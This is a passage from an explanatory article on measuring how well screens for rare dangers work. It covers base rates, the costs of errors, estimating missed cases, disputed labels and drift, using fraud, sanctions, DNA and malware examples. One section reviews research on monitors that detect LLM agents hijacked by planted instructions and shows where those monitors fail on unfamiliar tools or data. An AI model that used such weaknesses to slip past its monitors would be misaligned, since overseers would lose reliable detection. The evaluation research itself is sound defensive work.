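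Averaging calibrated precision over the levels of recall gives calibrated average precision, which developers can compare across test sets with different base rates. Siblini and colleagues, who work at the payments company Worldline, had fraud detection in mind, where the share of fraudulent payments can change tenfold from one day to the next. If ordinary average precision falls, the model may have become worse or fraud may just have become rarer, and the calibrated version rules out the second explanation. The researchers tested it on card payments, 0.17% of which were fraudulent, and it closely matched the average result of repeatedly resampling the data to the reference rate.

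The reference rate has to be realistic. On four very imbalanced datasets, measures calibrated to a base rate of 50% ranked models more like AUROC than like the original precision-based measures. Siblini and colleagues recommend using a historical average for monitoring and, for deployment planning, the lowest base rate the developer expects. The same correction works for F1, and *Steering LLMs?* (2026), a study of methods for controlling language models, uses it. The correction adjusts only the mix of dangerous and harmless cases, so calibrated precision will still be too high if the harmless cases in the test are easier than those in real traffic.

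### Putting a price on errors

Unlike these measures, *expected cost* accounts for how bad each kind of error is. It is the number of misses times the cost of a miss, plus the number of false alarms times the cost of a false alarm. If the bank acts on every alert, screen A misses 25 fewer dangerous cases than screen B but raises about 49,000 more false alarms. Screen A therefore has the lower expected cost only if a miss costs more than about 1,960 times as much as a false alarm.

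*Net benefit*, a measure common in medicine, is the number of dangerous cases caught minus a weighted number of false alarms, divided by the total number of cases. The weight is the harm of one false alarm divided by the benefit of catching one dangerous case. It also determines how likely a case must be to be dangerous before it is flagged. A doctor who operates on anyone with at least a 10% chance of cancer accepts up to nine unnecessary operations for each necessary one, so each unnecessary operation has a weight of one ninth.

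Van Calster and colleagues compare a model's net benefit with that of treating everyone and of treating no one. At the 10% threshold, the ovarian cancer model recommended advanced surgery for 414 of 434 women with malignant tumours and 164 of 460 with benign ones. Although the model had an AUROC of 0.91, its net benefit was 0.44, only slightly higher than the 0.43 for operating on everyone in this group, where almost half the women had cancer.

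For the bank, the next table gives net benefit per million cases, in units of one dangerous case caught.

| One miss is as bad as | Flag nothing | Screen B | Screen A | Flag everything |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 false alarms | 0 | 60 | −405 | −9,899 |
| 1,000 false alarms | 0 | 69 | 45 | −900 |
| 10,000 false alarms | 0 | 70 | 90 | 0 |
| 1 million false alarms | 0 | 70 | 95 | 99 |

The last row covers the case where a miss could be catastrophic. Once one miss is worse than about 190,000 false alarms, the best policy is to stop every customer. Someone who believes a single missed DNA order could start a pandemic might well weigh a miss that heavily, and by the formula, the company should then stop filling orders.

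One reason to distrust that conclusion is that the weight given to a miss should be the harm multiplied by the chance that it follows, and nobody can estimate that chance well. Most missed orders might lead to nothing. If an order could cause a million deaths, a one-in-a-million chance makes missing it as bad as one death, and a one-in-a-thousand chance makes it as bad as a thousand. The weight may therefore be wrong by a factor of a thousand or more. By comparison, clinicians from several countries who discussed the ovarian cancer model gave figures ranging only from 1.5 to 19 unnecessary operations per cancer.

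The formula also assumes that each false alarm does the same harm, however many there are. A bank can apologize to one delayed customer, but it may lose much of its business if it delays 50,000. Some of the harm also falls on the customers, who have no say in how much weight the formula gives a false alarm. Some people would also say that no number of delayed payments is as bad as one death.

A rough estimate of how bad a miss is can be enough for a practical choice, since the bank only needs to know whether a miss is better or worse than 1,960 false alarms. For a similar reason, Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, recommend judging models over a range of thresholds and base rates. They found that papers at three major machine-learning venues relied mostly on a single threshold or on the top-ranked cases.

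If the bank can review only 1,000 alerts, chosen at random, and lets the rest through, screen B finds more dangerous cases than screen A, whatever a miss costs. If the bank blocks every flagged customer until someone reviews the alert, screen A stops 95 dangerous customers but keeps tens of thousands of harmless ones waiting. A performance report therefore has to state what happens to alerts that nobody reviews.

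### A proposal for reporting

*Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* applies several of these ideas to systems that protect people from impersonation in calls and messages. It proposes measuring the share of attacks the system stops before the victim complies, the share of legitimate conversations it leaves alone, and how early it intervenes. It also proposes that developers report precision over a range of stated base rates. In its example, a system that stops 90% of attacks and leaves 99% of legitimate conversations alone has a precision of 47.6% if one conversation in 100 is an attack, 8.3% if one in 1,000 is, and 0.9% if one in 10,000 is.

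The proposal also pairs each attack with harmless conversations that share its surface features, such as urgency, a claim of authority or a request for money. Otherwise a system could do well by flagging every urgent request for money. A comparison group that gets no warnings would show how many attacks fail anyway, since a suspicious employee may refuse to pay without one.

These paired cases are hard negatives, so *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* warns against calculating precision from them without adjustment. For Shire and Kim's prompt-injection detector, treating the prompts written to resemble attacks as ordinary traffic would overstate the number of false alarms about fortyfold. A developer who follows the proposal needs both hard negatives and ordinary harmless cases, and should calculate precision from the ordinary ones.

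The proposal is conceptual and has no benchmark, so it doesn't yet show that developers can label such conversations consistently. Its requirement to state base rates is easier to adopt, because any developer who knows a screen's recall and false-positive rate can use the base rate to calculate its precision. Under the proposal, buyers and standards bodies would require this information too, so a vendor who advertises 99% accuracy would have to state the test conditions, the threshold and the assumed base rate.

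## How can anyone count the dangerous cases a screen misses?

Most of the measures above depend on recall, and few organisations know their screen's recall. The Financial Conduct Authority's *Sanctions systems and controls in our firms* (2026) reports that 95% of British financial firms with automated or repeat screening had found no true sanctions match among their clients since 2022, and 98% had found none in the payments they screened. Many of these firms probably have no sanctioned customers. But a firm whose screen missed every sanctioned customer could report the same result, because investigators rarely look at customers the screen hasn't flagged.

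### Recall from a screen's own records

Suppose a bank's screen flags 60 of 100 dangerous customers, and investigators confirm all 60. Police inquiries reveal three of the 40 it misses. The bank's records now contain 63 dangerous customers, 60 of them flagged, so the screen's recall appears to be 95% when it is actually 60%.

Medical researchers call this error *verification bias*. It arises when patients who test positive are more likely than others to get the definitive test for the illness. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review that found this bias in 54% of 112 studies in major medical journals.

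Begg and Greenes published a widely used correction for verification bias in 1983. In *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, Cronin and Vickers (2008) illustrate it with an invented programme that scans 500 people for cancer.

| Scan result | People | Biopsies | Cancers found | Estimated cancers among all |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 | 67 |
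| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 | 50 |

Among people who had a biopsy, the scan caught 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%. The correction for people who had no biopsy assumes that cancer is as common among them as among biopsied people with the same scan result. Under that assumption, the scan caught an estimated 67 of 117 cancers, or 57%.

The corrected figure depends on the five cancers found after a normal scan. If only two had been found, it would be 77%. With one it would be 87%, and with none 100%. Cronin and Vickers found the same weakness in a study of a cervical cancer test, which reported a corrected recall of 100%. A single missed case would have reduced that to 70%. The correction is therefore least reliable when investigators have confirmed only a few misses, as is usual with rare dangerous cases.

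It also assumes that only the scan result affects who gets a biopsy. If doctors chose those 40 people because of worrying symptoms, cancer was probably more common among them than among the other 360, which would make 57% too low. A bank that investigates unflagged customers only after a tip has the same problem.

Machine-learning researchers call a broader version of this problem *selective labels*, which Lakkaraju and colleagues introduced in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017). In their bail example, a court learns whether a defendant would fail to appear only if the judge releases him. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes a lender that had repayment records only for the loans its officers had approved, so nobody could check an AI system's judgement on the applicants they had turned down. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels*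 (2024) lists financial auditing and content moderation among other affected fields.

A model trained on selective labels can also be wrong about untested patients. Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026), in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, trained three models on heart recordings from patients whom doctors had sent for an invasive test. Among such patients, the models predicted who would need a procedure to restore blood flow with AUROCs of 0.740 to 0.770. Among untested patients, their AUROCs for serious heart problems within 30 days were 0.381 to 0.478, worse than chance. The two outcomes differ, so the figures aren't strictly comparable.

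Schubert and colleagues attribute the reversal to how doctors choose patients for testing. When a recording looks normal, doctors order the test mainly if something else worries them, and those patients are often ill. A model trained only on tested patients can learn to treat some normal-looking recordings as a sign of disease. A bank that trains its next screen only on past investigations runs a similar risk.

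Without any information about the unflagged cases, we can only put bounds on recall. The hypothetical screen described earlier caught 90 dangerous cases in a million and left about 990,000 cases unflagged. Its recall could be anywhere from 0.009%, if all the unflagged cases are dangerous, to 100%, if none are.

### Random audits and the rule of three

Investigating a random sample of unflagged cases can narrow those bounds, but even a large sample may contain no dangerous ones. In the example, ten of the 990,000 unflagged cases are dangerous, or about 1 in 100,000. An audit of 10,000 would therefore include 0.1 dangerous cases on average, and about nine in ten such audits would find none.

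If no errors appear in *n* independent cases, one can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 3/*n*. This is because the chance of seeing no errors when they occur at rate *p* is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. *Missing data as data* credits this *rule of three* to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. Drug companies use it to put an upper limit on the risk of a side effect that never appeared in their trials, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains.

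For the audit of 10,000 cases, the upper limit is 3 in 10,000, or about 297 missed cases among the 990,000. The screen's recall could be anywhere from 23% to 100%. To show that recall is at least 80%, the bank would have to audit about 132,000 cases and find no dangerous ones, but a sample that large would on average contain one of the ten missed cases.

The same rule determines how large a test set must be. The last column shows how many cases a developer needs if the screen makes one error.

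| Claim, at 95% confidence | Cases needed with no errors | Cases needed with one error |
|---|---:|---:|
| Recall above 90% | 30 dangerous | 47 dangerous |
| Recall above 99% | 300 dangerous | 474 dangerous |
| False-positive rate below 0.01% | 30,000 harmless | 47,400 harmless |
| False-positive rate below 0.001% | 300,000 harmless | 474,000 harmless |

These numbers apply only if the test cases are independent and resemble the cases the screen will be used on. Three hundred slight variations on one dangerous order provide much less evidence than 300 unrelated ones. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* adds that a count of zero depends on how thoroughly the researchers looked. An auditor who spends two minutes on each customer may find no sanctioned people because two minutes isn't long enough.

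Social networks have run such audits on a large scale. *Uncertainty Estimation for Community Standards Violation in Online Social Networks* (Torabi, Arora and colleagues, 2020) describes how Facebook estimated the share of violating posts among those its software had not removed. Staff could label about 1,000 items a day for each policy, but for some policies only 1 item in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 broke the rules, so on many days they found no violations. Pooling 30 days of work gave about 30,000 labels, and a longer period would have hidden sudden increases. Even if none of 30,000 random items broke the rules, that would show only that the violation rate is below 1 in 10,000.

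Torabi and colleagues grouped items by the classifier's score, estimated the rate in each group, and combined the estimates, weighting each by the size of its group. For the rarest violations, Facebook gave regulators an upper limit instead of a best estimate.

Random sampling works much better for common violations. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts adult nudity and sexual activity at 0.07% to 0.08% of Facebook views in the second quarter of 2026, so a sample of 10,000 views would contain about seven or eight examples. Meta samples views instead of posts (Facebook, 2019), so a post with a million views is a million times more likely to be sampled than a post with one view.

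Low prevalence, meaning that few views contain violations, doesn't imply high recall. Engadget's *Meta's latest transparency report details bullying on Facebook and Instagram* describes documents released by the whistleblower Frances Haugen, in which Facebook's researchers estimated that the company acted on only about 3% to 5% of hate speech. Facebook disputed the criticism and pointed to its low prevalence figures. Both sets of figures could be right, because prevalence stays low if hate speech is rare, even when the software misses nearly all of it.

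### Audits just below the threshold

An auditor can find more misses by looking where they are most likely. Suppose eight of the ten missed cases are among the 20,000 with scores just below the threshold. Auditing 10,000 of these would find four missed cases on average, 40 times as many as a random audit of the same size. Bank examiners in the United States test transactions on both sides of the threshold, according to BankersOnline's *Standards for effective AML transaction testing* (2019).

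To estimate the total number of misses, the auditor also has to sample the remaining cases, at a lower rate, and weight each sampled case by the inverse of its chance of selection. *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) tested this on a classifier that finds passages about wages in interview notes. Drawing 60 passages from each of ten groups, instead of sampling at random, reduced the spread of the recall estimates from 0.034 to 0.014.

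*Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (Marsigli and Lopez de Haro, 2026) combines such groups with heavier sampling of likely errors. On a set of handwritten digits, 100 labels chosen this way gave about a ninth of the squared error of 100 random ones. The gains depend on knowing roughly where the errors are. On a breast cancer dataset, sampling likely errors more heavily without using the groups did slightly worse than random sampling. Even the rarest errors in the experiments affected 0.44% of cases, 440 times the rate in the example.

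The two missed cases with low scores are still a serious problem. If the auditor also checks 1,000 of the other 970,000 unflagged cases, he will almost certainly find neither and will estimate recall at about 92%. If he finds one, it counts as 970 missed cases and the estimate falls to 8%. Audits near the threshold are useful for deciding whether to lower it, but they provide little information about dangerous cases that the screen gives low scores, which may include those of the people who try hardest to hide.

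### Planted cases

The operator can create dangerous cases and check whether the screen flags them, instead of searching for real ones it missed. A bank might insert invented customers with the names of sanctioned people, and covert test orders to DNA companies work the same way. Because the tester knows the right answer for every planted case, 300 are enough to test a claim of 99% recall.

Planted cases are particularly good at revealing faults outside the classifier. The FCA found that outdated lists and data the screen never received were among the causes of sanctions breaches. A bank that plants a newly listed name every week would soon notice if its list had stopped updating. Managers can also plant cases to test human reviewers rather than the screen.

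Recall measured on planted cases applies only to the kinds of case planted, and an average over several kinds depends on the mix. Suppose a screen catches every name that exactly matches the list but only half of those spelled differently. Its recall is 95% if nine in ten planted names are exact matches, and 55% if only one in ten is. Nobody knows the mix among the sanctioned people who apply for accounts, so neither average estimates recall in use. Reporting recall separately for each kind of case is more informative.

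Developers can also tune a system too closely to the test. According to the trade publication A-Team Insight's account of the FCA's work on synthetic bank data, firms could tune their systems to the patterns built into such data without detecting more crime in general. Testers can reduce this risk by planting new kinds of cases, but they still have to think of them.

### Misses that come to light later

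Police, regulators and a bank's own staff sometimes discover a miss long after the event. These real cases can reveal failures that no tester had thought to simulate. The FCA describes a bank that screened an outgoing payment. The payment came back shortly after its original sender had come under sanctions, but the bank didn't screen it again and returned the money instead of freezing it. Staff learned of the mistake only from a later monitoring alert.

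Missed cases that are discovered later give a minimum number of misses and therefore a maximum for recall. The maximum falls as more cases are discovered, so last year's performance tends to look better now than it will in a few years. Of the suspected sanctions breaches that British firms reported to the FCA in 2025, 35% concerned activity from earlier years, down from 48% in 2024. Some of those breaches had causes other than a missed match, such as mistakes in handling frozen assets. The discovered cases are also a biased sample, because they include only what other investigators looked for and managed to find.

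### Comparing two screens

Biologists have a method for estimating how many animals they haven't seen, which Petersen devised in 1896 to count migrating fish. Webster and Kemp (2012), in *Estimating Omissions from Searches*, apply it to any two searches for the same things. If search A finds *a* items, search B finds *b*, and *m* items appear in both, then:

estimated total = *a* × *b* / *m*

Suppose a bank runs two screens on the same customers and investigates every alert. Screen A finds 80 dangerous customers, screen B finds 60, and 48 of them are the same people. Screen A finds 48 of B's 60, which suggests that its recall is 80%. If the 80 customers it finds are 80% of the total, there are about 100 dangerous customers. The two screens together find 92, so they miss about eight.

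The calculation assumes that the screens err independently and that every dangerous customer is equally easy to find. If both screens miss another 30 dangerous customers, the estimate is still 100 while the true total is 130, and screen A's recall is 62%. Two products that compare names with the same list are likely to miss the same customers. The method is more convincing when the second search uses different information, such as payment patterns or tips from other banks.

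The estimate is also unreliable when the counts are small. If the screens find eight and six dangerous customers, with four in common, the simple formula puts the number missed by both at two. Webster and Kemp derive a more careful estimate, which assumes beforehand that every possible total is equally likely. Under that method, the average number missed is 7.5, with a standard deviation of about 11.

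### When experts disagree about what is dangerous

All of these methods require someone to decide which cases are dangerous, and experts often disagree. A bank may struggle to tell whether a sanctioned person controls a company through several layers of ownership. Synthetic DNA screening had no agreed standard for recognising a sequence of concern before the work described in *Developing a standard definition for sequences of concern* (Alexanian, Beal and colleagues, 2026).

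Four tools screened 1.1 million sequences from controlled pathogens and toxins, their uncontrolled relatives, and common laboratory material. The tools reached a consensus on whether to flag 80.5% of all the sequences, but only 52.8% of those from controlled pathogens and toxins. For most of the remaining controlled sequences, the evidence was too thin to require a flag or rule one out. One tool flagged a sequence and another cleared it for 4.4% of all sequences and 8.5% of the controlled ones.

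More discussion doesn't always settle such conflicts. An earlier comparison, *Progress and Prospects for a Nucleic Acid Screening Test Set* (Wheeler, Bartling and colleagues, 2024), had to leave 11.1% of the sequences from one bacterium undetermined because the science or the regulations were unclear. Alexanian and colleagues have since agreed on written rules that reduced the number of disputed sequences by 44.3% for controlled viruses, but by only 10.7% overall.

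Disputed labels limit how precise any score can be. If experts disagree about 15 of the 300 dangerous cases in a test, a screen that misses only those 15 has a recall of 95% by one definition and 100% by another. A larger test set wouldn't remove this uncertainty. The US standards institute NIST tried to avoid the problem by choosing clear examples. In *Inter-tool analysis of a NIST dataset*, Laird, Flyangolts and colleagues (2025) found that at least one of six tools still disagreed with the official label for about 8% of the 999 sequences. They traced many of the disagreements to different readings of the US guidance.

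A high score may therefore partly measure agreement with a convention. One tool in the NIST study raised fewer false alarms after its developers had talked with other toolmakers and adjusted their database to match. Such changes make screening more consistent, but as Alexanian and colleagues note, agreement between tools doesn't show that they are right. If the test labels come from a consensus of tools, an error they all share is scored as correct.

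Labelling errors distort results most in audits of unflagged cases. If reviewers wrongly label one in 1,000 harmless cases as dangerous, an audit of 10,000 will produce about ten false misses and, on average, 0.1 real ones. Even when violations are much more common, a change in labelling can look like a change in performance. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) attributes a rise in the measured prevalence of nudity, violent content and bullying largely to new reviewer training and procedures. A second reviewer can quickly recheck the ten supposed misses, but finding a dangerous case that the first reviewer wrongly passed would mean rechecking the other 9,990.

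## Why does a screen do worse in use than in its test?

Even if experts agree on every label, a test measures a screen's performance only on the cases in the test. The screen can do worse in use because those cases differed from real ones from the start, because the world changed afterwards, or because the people it is meant to detect changed their behaviour. Developers can correct an unrepresentative test before launch, but they can't test on cases that don't exist yet, so operators also have to keep checking for later changes.

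### The test cases were unlike real ones

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks with tools such as email and payment services. An attacker can hijack an agent by planting instructions in something it reads, and several research groups have built detectors that look for signs of hijacking in the record of the agent's actions. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) audited eleven evaluations of such detectors. In the test sets that included both normal cases and attacks or other anomalies, the attacks and anomalies made up 16% to 86% of cases. No evaluation varied that share, six reported no test on data from a second benchmark or source, and only one included attackers who adapt to the detector.

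Abbasi and colleagues then ran their own tests of detectors, starting with AgentDrift, a benchmark of 12,536 synthetic records of agents at work. They set the thresholds of the trained detectors to flag 80% of the attacks in the training data. They then used the results on the test data to calculate the precision each detector would have if 2% of sessions were attacks.

| Detector | AUROC | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision at a 2% attack rate |
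|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Regression on tool names and behaviour | 0.879 | 77% | 19.2% | 7.6% |
| Neural network that reads the sequence of tools | 0.936 | 68% | 4.5% | 23.8% |
| Word-frequency model | 0.999 | 76% | 0% | 100% |
| AlignmentCheck, an untrained monitor, with its own decision rule | 0.856 | 85% | 22.1% | 7.3% |

Despite its AUROC of 0.879, the regression would raise 12 false alerts for every real one. Its precision also depends on the mix of harmless sessions. It flags 12% of ordinary sessions and 39% of hard negatives, so its precision would be 11.7% if every harmless session were ordinary and 3.9% if every one were a hard negative. The 7.6% in the table assumes that 27% of harmless sessions are hard negatives. A company that knows its attack rate exactly but not this mix could still be wrong about its precision by a factor of two or three.

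The word-frequency model looks almost perfect because each category of synthetic record came from its own template. The token "2026", for example, appears in 74% of the ordinary training records but only 5% of the attacked ones. A detector can use such differences to do very well on the benchmark without learning anything about hijacked agents.

The researchers checked this by testing the same detectors on AgentDojo, a benchmark of recorded runs by real models. None of the detectors trained on AgentDrift ranked the new cases better than chance. Their AUROCs were between 0.47 and 0.52, and the word-frequency model scored 0.520. The same designs reached 0.74 to 0.996 after training on other AgentDojo tasks, so detectors can learn the benchmark.

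Abbasi and colleagues had not trained AlignmentCheck on either benchmark. It is a published prompt for having a language model judge whether each of an agent's actions serves the user's request. On AgentDojo, it had an AUROC of 0.93 with either of two language models. With the open model, Llama 3.3, it flagged 90% of hijacked runs and 17% of harmless ones, so only 9.6% of its alerts would be real at a 2% attack rate. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, 32% of alerts would be real at that rate on AgentDojo (confidence interval 20% to 59%), but only 5.4% on AgentDrift. Meta had evaluated the prompt on AgentDojo before releasing it, so the results there may be somewhat inflated.

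Real agents also use tools that never appeared in the training data. To imitate this, the researchers hid tool names during testing. With every name visible, the neural network beat the regression, which beat a simpler detector that doesn't use names. With every name hidden, the order reversed. The neural network's AUROC fell from 0.936 to 0.674 and its false-positive rate rose from 4.5% to 74%, while the simple detector's AUROC stayed at 0.830. Hiding about half the names was enough to remove the advantage of using them.

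The neural network had a placeholder for unknown tools but never learned how to treat it, because no training record contained one. When the researchers retrained the network with a fifth of the tool names randomly replaced by the placeholder, its false-positive rate stayed between 5% and 7%. That repair doesn't fix every detector's threshold. Another detector has no such gap because it converts the text of each step into numbers, but its false-positive rate still rose from 0.1% on familiar kinds of work to between 5% and 11% on three unfamiliar kinds. When banking was the unfamiliar kind, its recall fell to 35%.

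Abbasi and colleagues turned these findings into a checklist for evaluating such detectors:

- Report AUROC together with average precision and with precision at a fixed threshold, for stated attack rates such as 1% to 10%.
- Describe the harmless cases behind each precision figure, and give the false-positive rate for each kind of harmless case and the recall for each kind of attack.
- State how many of the tool calls in each test involve tools from the training data, and include a test with many new tools.
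- Set thresholds without looking at the test data, and report how they hold up on each test set. If new tools are likely, hide some tool names during training.
- Include a simple detector that reads only the text, to show how much of the benchmark it can solve from wording.
- When testing on a second benchmark, also train and test the same design within that benchmark, and explain how failed attacks are labelled.
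- Put released and untrained monitors through the same tests, including their own decision rules at a stated attack rate.

The sharp drop in performance between benchmarks was measured on only one pair, in one direction, and the second benchmark had only 392 harmless runs. The two benchmarks differ in their tools, attacks, labels and origin, so it isn't clear from the results which difference caused the drop. The researchers also built most of the detectors themselves, and published detectors may do better. Still, a buyer would be unwise to assume that a strong score on one benchmark will carry over to their own traffic.

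### The world changed after the test

A screen's cases, or what counts as dangerous, can change over time, which researchers call *drift*. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) distinguishes "real" drift, where the same features come to mean something different, from "virtual" drift, where only the mix of cases changes. Adding a lawful customer's name to a sanctions list, for example, causes real drift. Drift can also be abrupt, gradual, incremental or recurring.

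Someone running a screen will find it more useful to ask whether the base rate, the kinds of case or the definition of danger has changed. The table shows how each change affects the hypothetical screen described earlier, which checks a million cases, 100 of them dangerous, with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate.

| Change | Recall | Precision | Dangerous cases flagged | Alerts | Accuracy |
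|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 90% | 0.89% | 90 | 10,089 | 99.0% |
| Dangerous cases become half as common | 90% | 0.45% | 45 | 10,045 | 99.0% |
| Half of the dangerous cases are of a new kind, which the screen catches 20% of the time | 55% | 0.55% | 55 | 10,054 | 99.0% |
| New rules make 100 more cases dangerous, and the screen flags one of them | 46% | 0.90% | 91 | 10,089 | 99.0% |
| Harmless behaviour changes and false alarms double | 90% | 0.45% | 90 | 20,088 | 98.0% |

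Only the last change is obvious from the number of alerts, because it doubles the reviewers' work. The new rules halve recall, but the screen flags exactly the same cases as before and its precision hardly changes. None of the changes that involve dangerous cases is visible in the accuracy figure.

A test that ignores time can overstate how well a screen will work in use, as it did for two detectors of malicious software. Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024), in *TESSERACT*, collected 259,230 Android apps from 2014 to 2018, about 10% of them malware. They tested Drebin, a well-known detector, in the usual way, by mixing all the years, training on nine tenths of the apps and testing on the rest. Its F1 score was 0.85. When they trained it on apps from 2014 and tested it on later ones, the score fell to 0.47. The score of a deep-learning version fell from 0.84 to 0.36.

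Malware comes in families of closely related programs. Splitting the data at random usually puts at least one member of each family in the training set, so the detector has been trained on a relative of nearly every program in the test. In real use, new families keep appearing that it was not trained on. Kan and colleagues point out that this problem is separate from the base-rate fallacy, because a test that ignores time gives misleading results whichever measure the developer reports.

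Drebin's F1 score averaged 0.75 in the first three months after training and 0.14 in the last three months of the fourth year. In between, it had fallen to 0.31 at the start of the third year but recovered to 0.55 shortly before the final drop, so a single check then would have been reassuring.

Kan and colleagues propose three rules for a realistic test:

- Every training case must be older than every test case.
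- The dangerous and harmless cases in each period must come from the same dates. Otherwise a detector may learn to tell old apps from new ones instead of malware from ordinary software.
- The share of dangerous cases in the test must be close to the share in real use.

Unrealistic training and test data can inflate a screen's score. When both sets were 90% malware and the years were mixed together, Drebin's F1 score was 0.98, about twice the realistic figure.

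Changing the share of malware in the training data didn't solve the problem. Training Drebin on 95% malware raised its average recall over the four years from 39% to 75%, but false alarms rose from 3,201 to 48,891 and precision fell from 75% to 25%.

Newer detectors have the same weakness. *McNdroid* (Kamol, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) tested several designs on 858,859 Android apps from 2013 to 2025. One of the better designs had an F1 score of 92% on apps from its training years, 40% on somewhat later apps and 36% on much later ones. Its AUROC fell less, with scores of 98%, 82% and 84% on the same three groups. The detector could still rank malware above ordinary apps fairly well, so much of the drop in F1 may have come from a threshold that no longer fitted or from a change in the share of malware. The scores varied widely from year to year, but a developer who reported only AUROC would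 have missed most of the decline.

The amount of drift depends on the data. *LAMDA* (2025) found strong drift in one collection of Android malware and only modest changes in another. Retraining helps, but sometimes not for long. *DRIFT* (2026) tested detectors of the domain names that malicious programs generate, and found that models trained on recent data began with low error rates but got worse within a year or two.

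### Customs fraud: a screen that learns only from its own alerts

Customs offices usually inspect only a few percent of imports, so they rarely learn what their screens miss. In *Active Learning for Human-in-the-Loop Customs Inspection*, Kim, Mai and colleagues (2020) used data from three African countries that had inspected nearly every import, so they could simulate what would have happened if a screen had chosen a tenth of the imports for inspection and learned only from those.

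In a live pilot of their earlier fraud model, the researchers found that drift "could be fatal" to its performance. In the simulation for one country, T, inspections chosen by the model secured 15.6% of the extra duties that a perfect choice would have brought in, compared with 11.1% for inspections chosen at random. When the model chose 90% of the inspections and the rest were random, the share rose to 56.7%. The random inspections themselves would have secured only about 1%, so nearly all of the improvement came from what the model learned from them.

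Trade in country T had changed a great deal. For example, two countries supplied most of one commodity in 2015, but from 2017 a third country became the main source. A screen that inspects only what already looks suspicious has little chance of learning about fraud in new trade. With no new examples to train on, it keeps choosing the same sort of import. This is the selective-labels problem described earlier, and it recurs every week.

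Mai, Hoang and colleagues (2021), in *Customs Fraud Detection in the Presence of Concept Drift*, found the same decline with a different model. In the last six months of the simulation for country T, inspecting only what the model flagged was no more precise than inspecting at random. When one inspection in ten was random, precision was more than four times higher. The difference was especially large for importers new to the model. A version that adjusted its share of random checks secured 13.2% of the possible revenue from them, compared with 1.1% for the version without random checks.

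In two other countries, M and N, the screen's performance didn't decline over time. Mai and colleagues found that it did best there without random checks, while Kim and colleagues found that the checks helped very slightly. The two papers share authors and much of their data, so their findings aren't fully independent. Still, they show that random checks that restore a screen's performance in one country may waste inspections in another.

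Research on card fraud provides some evidence against random checks. *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (2021) cites a study in which investigating the most suspicious transactions was also the best way to train the model. This may be because new fraud in that study still resembled old fraud. *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2018) reports that random sampling works better when changes occur among transactions unlike those investigators normally check, though on its own it detects very little fraud.

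Random checks are also much less useful when dangerous cases are very rare. About 8% of country T's imports were fraudulent, so 1,000 random inspections would find roughly 80 examples to learn from. A bank or DNA company would find almost none, so it has to rely more on planted cases and outside information.

### How late labels hide drift

An operator who reruns last year's test on an unchanged screen will get last year's result, however much the world has changed. To notice a decline, the operator needs labels for recent cases, which often arrive late. In *Credit Card Fraud Detection and Concept-Drift Adaptation with Delayed Supervised Information*, Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues (2015) explain that investigators have time to check only a few alerts, and that labels for the vast majority of transactions come later.

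An operator who has labels only for alerts can't tell whether dangerous cases have become rarer or the screen is missing more of them. In the table above, the number of dangerous cases that reviewers confirm falls from 90 to 45 when such cases become rarer, and to 55 when a new kind appears that the screen mostly misses. If the misses take six months to come to light, the records will look fine for most of that time.

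Many monitoring systems therefore look for changes in the screen's inputs, which requires no labels. This can't detect every kind of drift. When a government adds a customer to a sanctions list, the customer's records stay the same, so a monitor that watches only those records can't detect the change. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) cites proofs that nobody can predict a model's decline with certainty from unlabelled data without making assumptions about what kinds of change can occur. Lafrance, Khoury and Tremblay (2026), in *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation*, changed the relationships between variables in simulated survey data and found weaknesses in a classifier that standard statistical monitors didn't reveal.

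False alarms are common too, because inputs can change a lot without making a screen less accurate. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) proposes monitoring how much models disagree with one another instead of how much the data have changed. If two models agreed on last year's cases but disagree on this year's, the new cases are probably unfamiliar to them. However, if both models make the same mistakes, they will still agree, and this method will miss the failure.

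Monitoring a screen's inputs is still useful for deciding when to look more closely. Mai and colleagues scored how much each new batch of imports differed from the imports of the previous four weeks. Higher scores went with lower revenue from the screen's choices, with a correlation of −0.55 in country T but only −0.23 in country C. The score therefore accounted for about 30% of the variation in revenue in T and 5% in C, which is enough to justify extra inspections but not to measure how well the screen is working.

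A simpler measure, based on Abbasi and colleagues' work on unseen tools, is for the operator to track how many current cases involve something absent from the screen's training data, such as a new tool, a new payment format or a new supplier country. This shows when the original test has become less relevant, though it won't reveal a change in the rules.

Adjusting the threshold just to bring the number of alerts back to normal is risky. Abbasi and colleagues tried this with 200 unlabelled sessions from each unfamiliar kind of work. The regression's false-positive rate fell from 50–72% to 22–31%, but the neural network's recall fell to 12–27%, so it would have missed most attacks while giving reviewers a manageable workload.

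A small supply of fresh labels is more useful than any of these substitutes. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) describes a test that tracks a model's running error and raises an alarm only if the error rises too far above its original level, while limiting the chance of raising that alarm wrongly. For a rare danger, overall error has the same defect as accuracy, so an operator would need to track the screen's misses and false alarms separately. Random audits can show whether false alarms are increasing. Planted cases can quickly show whether recall has fallen for the kinds of case they include.

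### The people it looks for adapted

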